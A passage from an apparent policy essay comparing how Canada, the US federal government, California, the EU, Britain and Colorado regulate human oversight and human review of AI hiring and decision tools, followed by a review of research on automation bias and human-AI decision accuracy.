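The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, safety, and access to employment or government services. The definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency's hiring tool remains high-impact even if the agency adds a recruiter. The agency could still argue that the tool's ranking was only one of several factors, and therefore not a principal basis for rejecting anyone. Canada's directive leaves less room for that argument because it covers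 any system that helps an official decide.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its impact
- monitor it while it is in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight, intervention and accountability
- offer affected people a way to appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public

The memorandum's practice on human oversight is hardly more precise than the statutes discussed so far. Oversight has to suit the use, and where practicable the system needs a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm. An agency could not tell from this whether a recruiter must open every file or may check only a weekly sample of rejections. The memorandum has no counterpart to Canada's levels, so the same words apply to a benefits tool and to a system that controls a dam.

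An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. A waiver could be sensible for a system that has to react faster than a person can. But the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, and "unacceptably impede" leaves a lot to their judgement.

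Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place. They were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. As written, this requirement is stronger than anything in Canada's directive, but OMB and the agencies themselves are responsible for enforcing it, and a rejected applicant can't sue under the memorandum.

The public can follow some of this through the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish. In its 2025 inventory, released in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field, as high-impact and already deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using the app, reported that it was still developing monitoring protocols and would identify potential impacts in an assessment. The memorandum calls for that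 assessment before deployment, although the agency could have replied that the deadline was still two months away. Without the inventory, outsiders would have had trouble noticing the problem. But agencies report on their own safeguards in these inventories, and the entry does not show whether an officer ever overruled the app.

### California's test for a real reviewer

California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency. Voters created the agency in 2020 through a ballot measure that amended the state's consumer privacy law and instructed the agency to write regulations on people's rights when businesses use automated decision-making technology. The agency's first formal draft, in November 2024, covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions as well as technology that replaces them. That included tools that produce a score a recruiter uses as a key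 factor, so the draft would have covered most tools that rank applicants.

Business groups objected that this was too broad, and Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to hold back. In May 2025 the agency published a narrower text, and its board adopted the final version that July. The regulations now cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's role to count as human involvement, that person must:

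- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

These conditions would settle several disputes about the hiring tool. A recruiter who clicks "approve" four hundred times without reading anything has not analysed the output, so the company has used the tool without human involvement. A recruiter who studies every CV but needs a manager's signature to reverse a ranking lacks the required authority. Interviewing the shortlisted applicants doesn't make up for leaving a rejected applicant's file unopened.

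Article 26 of the EU's AI Act also requires overseers to have competence and authority, but it doesn't expressly require them to review a particular decision. California's wording requires such a review for any decision that a company wants to treat as made by a human. It doesn't specify how long a review must take, how many files one person can handle or what counts as analysis, so it's unclear whether a recruiter who spends 36 seconds on each CV would comply.

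California's test also describes a competent reviewer in some detail but, unlike an oversight duty, does not require a company to have one. A company that meets all three conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions, but even a company that meets none of them can use the tool if it gives applicants notice, information about how the tool was used and, in some cases, a way to opt out. The narrowing of the rules weakened protection for applicants, because a company with an attentive recruiter does not have to give them the notice that the first draft would have required, even if the tool's ranking heavily influences that recruiter.

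The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. There is no enforcement record yet. The agency and the state's attorney general can both seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before adjustment for inflation. If each of 400 applicants counted as a separate violation, the maximum at $2,500 each would be $1 million.

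### Precision and permanence

| | Canada's directive | US memorandum M-25-21 | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Treasury Board | OMB | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Legal basis | Financial Administration Act | AI in Government Act of 2020, among others | State consumer privacy law, as amended by voters |
| Who must comply | About 97 federal institutions | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Private businesses covered by the privacy law |
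| Who can withdraw it | Treasury Board | OMB | The agency's board, through a new public rulemaking |
| What follows a breach | Internal measures, possibly loss of funding | The agency is supposed to stop using the system | Fines or civil penalties |
| Most precise part | Which systems need a human decision | Which uses count as high-impact | What a reviewer must do |

Officials have written some rules that a legislature would struggle to write. A parliament is unlikely to debate the weights of 106 questions, or to amend a statute because a new kind of model needs an extra question. But a legislature could have enacted California's description of a real reviewer, which takes up three short clauses and depends on no particular technology. A legislature could also have enacted Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at the upper levels. The administrators' detail was needed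 mostly to sort systems, and much less to describe what a person has to do.

The Canadian and US rules are also easier to write because each government is giving orders to itself. It can require a department to publish its assessment, and tolerate some vagueness, without having to defend a fine in court. A private employer facing a penalty would be entitled to more certainty. The rules also help people rejected by private companies only indirectly. Mabkhout mentions that government purchasing might encourage vendors to build the directive's principles into their products. A vendor that added an override screen for a federal department might keep it in the version it sells to a furniture chain, but the chain wouldn't have to use it.

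California's regulations show that later rules can bind private companies too, if a statute empowers an agency to make them and requires it to do so. Such rules are also harder to withdraw than Treasury Board or OMB policies, which can be changed through much lighter procedures. The agency would have to publish a proposal, take comments and vote in public, and the statute would still require it to have rules on the subject. OMB's M-25-21, by contrast, replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. The earlier memorandum required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative. M-25-21 dropped that requirement without a vote in Congress.

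Canada's experience is more reassuring. Its directive is no better protected against withdrawal than the US memorandum, but the government has kept it since 2019 and strengthened it in 2023 and 2025. AIDA, the bill that was supposed to bind private companies, never became law. A rule that ministers can cancel at any time may therefore last, but this depends a good deal on politics, and people affected by the decisions have to rely on each new government wanting to keep the rule.

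## Can a right to human review replace a duty to oversee the system?

A legislature can give affected people a right to human review instead of telling companies how to supervise their AI systems. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, has included such a right since it took effect in 2018, and Britain rewrote its version in 2025. Colorado's right takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the state repealed a law that combined a similar right with much wider duties.

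### Which errors each one catches

A human review happens only if a rejected applicant requests it, and by then the company may already have filled the job. The company has to start human oversight itself, and can do so before any rejection goes out.

A right to review works best for mistakes that the applicant can recognise. If the tool misread a foreign degree, the applicant knows what the degree is, whereas a recruiter checking a weekly sample might never open that file. The right works badly for patterns across applicants. A woman whom the tool marked down for a career break sees only her own rejection and can't tell that the tool treats most women with career breaks the same way. No one asks for a review of a mistake in their favour either, so a weak candidate whom the tool shortlisted stays on the list.

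Suppose the tool rejects 360 of 400 applicants, 18 of them wrongly. If one in ten rejected applicants asks for a review, and those wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the others, the company reopens 36 files and finds about two of the 18 errors. A recruiter who opened 36 rejected files at random would also find about two. But an overseer who noticed that both errors involved career breaks could have the setting changed and go back through the other 324 files. Someone answering individual requests could do that only if the company gave them the job and the power, and a right to review doesn't require the company to do so.

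### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The provision is stronger than the word "right" suggests, because the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted it as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company that lets its tool send out rejections by itself therefore needs one of three exceptions:

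- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a specific law, that law must provide the safeguards.

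Consent is a doubtful basis in recruitment, since an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more useful to employers. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically draw up a shortlist without an automated sift. An employer with 400 applications would find it harder to argue that automation was necessary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus package to allow automated decisions under this exception even if a person could have made them, which would remove much of that difficulty.

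The word "solely" matters more than any of the exceptions. If a recruiter takes a real part in the rejection, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant has no right under it to human review, however much the tool influenced the recruiter. To prevent abuse, the same guidelines require more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The recruiter who clicks "approve" four hundred times would fail that test, but the applicant would have to find out how the recruiter worked before arguing this.

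### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but would not say how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

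The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

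The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a recruiter at the end of an automated process. If a company rejects nearly everyone below a certain rank, the ranking may count as the decision, even if a recruiter confirms each rejection. The Court set no percentage, so a company's records of how often its recruiters depart from the ranking would probably be important evidence.

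It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to hiring. SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, which made it directly responsible to them under the GDPR. A vendor that runs a screening tool on an employer's instructions usually doesn't make those decisions, so the applicant would normally have to bring the claim against the employer. If the employer also calculates the score, there is no third party, and the applicant would do better to argue that the recruiter's confirmation was a token gesture.

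Even if SCHUFA is read broadly, Article 22 of the GDPR is very different from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply whether or not a recruiter makes the final decision. Article 22 applies when human involvement is missing, so a company can avoid it by genuinely involving a person.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act makes law roughly what the European guidelines had only recommended.

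Under the Act, a British company also no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant automated decision, unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. It can generally rely on its legitimate interests, which is a much easier basis for an employer to establish. In return, it must always have safeguards that give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So the law now allows a fully automated sift of 400 CVs, and the applicants' protection depends mostly on what they do afterwards.

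Parliament left open what counts as meaningful human involvement. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not involve it, subject to the approval of both Houses. A minister could use this power to declare that a recruiter who only confirms a list is not meaningfully involved, or that a brief look is enough. No such regulations accompanied the new articles when they came into force on 5 February 2026, and the Act sets no deadline for making any.

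This gap matters less than the one in Ontario's law, where the oversight duty covers nobody until the cabinet acts. The British test applied from the first day, and a court can decide what "meaningful" means without waiting for a minister. The risk is that a later government could define the term broadly enough to remove most hiring tools from the safeguards, which would need a vote in Parliament but no new act.

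### Colorado's first attempt

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. It required vendors and the companies using their tools to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. A company using AI to hire would have had to run a risk-management programme, carry out regular impact assessments and tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination it discovered. The Act did not expressly require a human overseer, but the impact assessment had to describe the company's oversight process.

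A rejected applicant would also have had the right to learn the main reasons for the rejection, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if that was technically feasible. These rights would have complemented the programme and the assessments, which might have revealed that the tool was marking down women with career breaks. An appeal could have overturned the rejection of someone whose degree the tool had misread.

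Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations about what he called a "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a working group to revise it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they only postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, arguing among other things that it violated freedom of speech, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to delay enforcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision to the lawsuit and extensive pressure from industry in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

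On 14 May 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 Act before any company had to comply with it. The bill removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, but kept notice, correction and human review.

Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the 2024 Act, was also a lead sponsor of its replacement, and Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the original in the House, signed on too. They faced a lawsuit and a governor who had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, so the replacement probably reflects what they could get more than what they wanted. According to the statute, the legislature left some details to the attorney general because useful disclosures may differ between fields such as lending and hiring.

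The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, was more critical. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) described the repealed duties as important safety and testing requirements and the surviving rights as limited. EPIC also objected that many of the organisations likely to use such tools are exempt. Insurers and most health-care bodies, for example, have broad exemptions, except when hiring.

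### What the new statute gives the applicant

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the hiring company to disclose that it uses the tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the company must explain the decision and the tool's role in it, and tell the applicant how to use their rights. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review" and for corrections to factual errors, but not to opinions, predictions or scores.

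The statute defines that review in some detail. The company must designate someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence, such as the CV itself
- be trained to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

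This is at least as demanding as the EU's description of an overseer in Article 26 of the AI Act, and a legislature wrote it without waiting for a regulator. But the company has to provide the review only when someone asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute doesn't require anyone to monitor the tool in the meantime. The vendor must supply instructions for monitoring it, but the company doesn't have to follow them under the statute.

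Discrimination law still applies, and the Act makes it a little more useful. Courts must divide responsibility for unlawful discrimination between vendor and employer according to fault, and a contract generally cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. That gives both some reason to look for patterns of discrimination, though they no longer have to.

### When does a tool materially influence a rejection?

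These rights apply only if the tool "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the applicant. This covers many more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a recruiter's involvement doesn't automatically end the applicant's rights. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out that Colorado's law, unlike California's narrower rules, also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision. Colorado's law also sets no minimum company size.

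The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify the test, and his office began by asking the public to choose between two versions, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, the tool's output falls outside the law only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it can also fall outside if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

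Under both versions, if the tool ranks an applicant low, the recruiter sees the ranking and the company rejects the applicant, the law presumes that the tool materially influenced the rejection. The versions differ in how the company can rebut this. Under the first, it could show that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the ranking. Under the second, it would be enough to show that the recruiter had the necessary authority and knowledge, independently analysed substantial other information and found that it supported the rejection. The second version might therefore not cover a rejection where the recruiter looked at the ranking first and then studied the CV properly.

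The department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the second version. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed that but wanted the presumption narrowed. Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained recruiter triggers it by independently reaching the same conclusion as an accurate tool. He thinks this weakens the incentive to have people review anything.

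He is right that agreement alone proves little. But the presumption only decides who must produce the evidence, and the company knows what its recruiter read, while the applicant does not. An employer whose recruiters keep short notes should be able to rebut the presumption. If the tool ranked an applicant so low that nobody opened the file, the company cannot show independent judgement under either version.

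### The attorney general's draft on reviewers

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and on the right to review by 1 January 2027, the day the rights take effect. His office published a first draft on 11 August and held a hearing on 26 October. Canada's AIDA and Ontario's law set no such deadline. The drafting has moved quickly, but companies may see the final rules only days before they have to follow them.

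The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), adds several requirements to the statutory definition. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. No automated decision tool may assist with the review. The company has 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review and give specific reasons. It must also record who did the review, what evidence they had and the reasons for their decision.

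The time limits are a serious weakness for job applicants. A company could take 30 days to send the explanation and another 45 to review the case, so even an applicant who asked at once could wait 75 days after the rejection for an answer. The draft requires the company to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime "where possible", but few employers will hold a vacancy open for two and a half months.

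The draft also lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, the cost and the company's size. The company has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing. A single job rejection probably wouldn't qualify, so an employer that received dozens of requests about one vacancy could try to argue that reviewing them all would cost too much.

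One of the draft's own examples weakens the right further. In it, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card because of a low credit score. The reviewer checks that the tool worked as intended and confirms the refusal, without having to look at the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which defines a reviewer as someone who considers relevant, available primary evidence. A hiring company could apply the same logic to a tool designed to mark down applicants for career breaks, because that tool would also be working as intended. An applicant could get a fuller review by arguing that the tool had considered the wrong factor, but would first have to find out that it had.

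Business groups think the draft goes too far. Crenshaw writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, and that the interim draft is still more prescriptive. His summary leaves out the statute's requirements on primary evidence, access to information and not defaulting to the system's output. He also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else for staged dates starting with human review. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints about the timetable from technology and banking groups. The attorney general's office has kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

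EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step in their October comments. But Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

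### What the rejected applicant can demand

| Law | When the applicant has the right | What the applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No person was genuinely involved, or the decision drew strongly on another firm's score | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, if the company relies on a contract or consent |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There was no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
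| Colorado's 2024 Act, which never took effect | The tool was a substantial factor in the rejection | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | The tool materially influenced the rejection | An explanation, correction of facts, and human review if commercially reasonable |

An applicant whose file nobody opened has a reasonable claim under every law in the table. If a recruiter read the CV for a few minutes with the ranking on the screen, the applicant probably has no claim in the EU or Britain. In Colorado, the outcome would depend on how much the recruiter relied on the CV rather than the ranking. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules generally require an opt-out or a human appeal, but not for a tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination.

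The right to human review applies only to applicants who ask for it. Nobody seems to publish figures on how many rejected applicants do, and Colorado may not produce any, because the annual report its attorney general must send legislators from 2028 covers enforcement actions and cure periods but not reviews.

The nearest evidence comes from American health insurance, where patients have long been able to appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are probably more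 likely to appeal, so the refusals that went unchallenged may have been wrong less often. But the figures make it hard to assume that people who don't appeal have no grounds for complaint. A job applicant has less reason to appeal than a patient, since the job may already be filled and other employers are hiring.

In one of the Colorado department's examples, an employer uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview and sends notices to the other 77. At the Medicare Advantage rate, nine of the 77 would ask for a review, and at the marketplace rate, probably none would. If a reviewer found that the tool had misjudged one of the nine because of a career break, the employer would have to tell that applicant. Neither Colorado's statute nor the August draft would require the employer to reopen the files of the 68 who hadn't asked for a review.

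## Does required human oversight prevent harm?

A duty of human oversight would require a company that uses AI in hiring to check its rejections without waiting for applicants to ask. This is worthwhile only if the reviewers catch mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, and thinks the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny. In research so far, reviewers often miss a system's errors or add their own, though in some settings they make its decisions fairer or more accurate.

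### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence mostly suggests they can't. Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a system, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, or require human input to be "meaningful".

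He also thinks these policies can make things worse, because they make a flawed system look acceptable without improving it. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm would normally have to defend it. Once an official has to approve the output, the agency can reply that a human makes the decision, and it can blame the official if the decision turns out badly.

In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court relied on human oversight much as Green feared. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and whose maker kept its method secret. The court let judges use the scores in sentencing, with a written warning about their limits, partly because a judge could weigh a score against other information and disregard it. The court did not require evidence that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

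Green proposes two steps before an agency may use an algorithm. The agency must first justify using one at all and show empirically that its planned form of oversight works. The public must then be able to review that justification, and the agency must get democratic approval. The second step would suit government agencies better than private companies, which can't put their hiring software to a public vote. The first could work for companies too, because a vendor could run the necessary tests before selling its tool. Those tests would need to compare the system with decisions made without AI, since officials and recruiters also make mistakes, and a rule that blocked every imperfect system could leave people with something worse.

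*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the label "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it implies safety without revealing what the human does. It calls for research on, among other things, how often these people override the system. The override rate at a company that uses AI in hiring would be useful to know, although a low rate could mean either that the tool is good or that the recruiters aren't paying attention.

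### When a second opinion helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To make results from different tasks comparable, the paper expressed each gap in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation.

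On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a recruiter does in accepting or rejecting an applicant, they also did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27).

The average conceals a large difference. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment with hotel reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. Applied to 400 cases, its accuracy rates for the reviews and the birds would give these numbers of correct answers:

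| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 292 (73%) | 220 (55%) | 276 (69%) |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 292 (73%) | 324 (81%) | 360 (90%) |

Adding a person would result in 16 fewer correct answers on the hotel reviews and 68 more on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems in their data, a person made the final decision, so these results are directly relevant to laws that require this.

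These findings are a problem for laws that require human oversight, because the better a tool becomes, the more likely its overseer is to make its results less accurate. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to performance, although legislators often count on them to make oversight work.

But legislatures care about more than average accuracy. A recruiter who changes a few correct rankings but notices that the tool marks down women with career breaks may do more good than harm. The effects also varied widely between experiments, many of which used students or online workers. All the systems tested date from before mid-2023. Today's are far more capable, so more of them probably do better alone, but the old figures don't show how much human involvement would now reduce accuracy.

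### Professionals with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is much closer to the hiring example. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

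In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers randomly gave 477 of the professionals the generic AI's grades, 474 the fair AI's grades and 460 no AI grades. They told the group with the generic AI's grades that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

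Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender preference disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, so the warning seems to have had little effect. That is a bad sign for the item in Article 14(4) of the AI Act that relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

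The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it compared people who had the generic AI with people who had no AI, but not with the generic AI deciding alone. The professionals followed the grades only weakly, choosing an applicant who was two grades ahead only about 55% of the time. They therefore probably discriminated against women less than the AI would have alone. Most would also have earned significantly more by following either AI throughout.

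Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (distrusting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement) rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to get the applicants they already preferred. Overseers can therefore intervene too much as well as too little, and a duty to "override" the tool would only address too little intervention.

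Adding up numbers is not much like a job. The researchers also did not check the models on a separate set of people, so they may have overstated the models' accuracy. The participants had no training as overseers, and nobody had asked them to correct the AI's bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An employer could provide that guidance, so the experiment is a better test of oversight by ordinary professionals without training or guidance than of a well-run oversight programme.

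### Recruiters who improved the shortlist

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment in Denmark. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip them. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

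Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so that 1 means equal chances and lower figures mean that women do worse:

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |

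If 10% of the men in a group were selected, these ratios would mean that 7.0%, 8.1% and 8.5% of the women were selected. When recruiters chose only from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.791. It rose to 0.876 among the candidates they found by searching afterwards. Part of the improvement therefore came from looking beyond the AI's list. A recruiter who sees only a screening tool's shortlist can't do that, which is a good reason for an oversight rule to cover the applicants the tool left out.

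The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, often by how difficult the job looked, so the gap between the last two rows may partly reflect differences between the jobs. The comparison with the AI alone is hypothetical. The ratio covers everyone with an available CV, qualified or not, and Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. Kaya and Bogers report that men were still over-represented in 85% of job categories. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

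Even so, these recruiters worked under conditions that many overseers lack. They did the search themselves, the screen hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, and they viewed over a hundred CVs for a typical vacancy. The ratio rose as they gave candidates more attention, from those they only saw to those they contacted. That would be hard to reproduce by having someone approve a finished list of rejections.

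### Automation bias, training and workload

Automation bias was familiar in aviation long before machine learning. It tends to get worse as a system gets better, because someone who has seen a tool succeed for months has good reason to pay it less attention. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports second-hand on an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. This is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

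In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. They were much more compliant than the Joint Research Centre's professionals, perhaps because they had less hiring experience or because nobody had warned them. Lawmakers can't assume that overseers will err in a particular direction.

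The same team found that taking an implicit bias test before screening helped a little, making participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The evidence on AI training is less encouraging. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a language model to consult on six diagnostic cases. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating AI output critically. Those who received correct advice throughout scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training prevented a larger drop.

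More experience with a faulty system may not help much either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article published in The Parliament Magazine when the AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds. It also gives examples of people overseeing algorithms successfully, such as British child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

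An AI tool can lead expert overseers to stop using their expertise. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with a high-quality AI, but benefited from a lower-quality one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". A company that appointed its most senior recruiter as overseer and bought the best available tool might therefore get worse results than it expected.

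There is less evidence on workload. Psychologists list it among the causes of automation bias. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratios fluctuated. But none of these studies shows how many files a recruiter can safely review in an afternoon, so a legislature that set a limit by statute would mostly be guessing.

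### Robodebt

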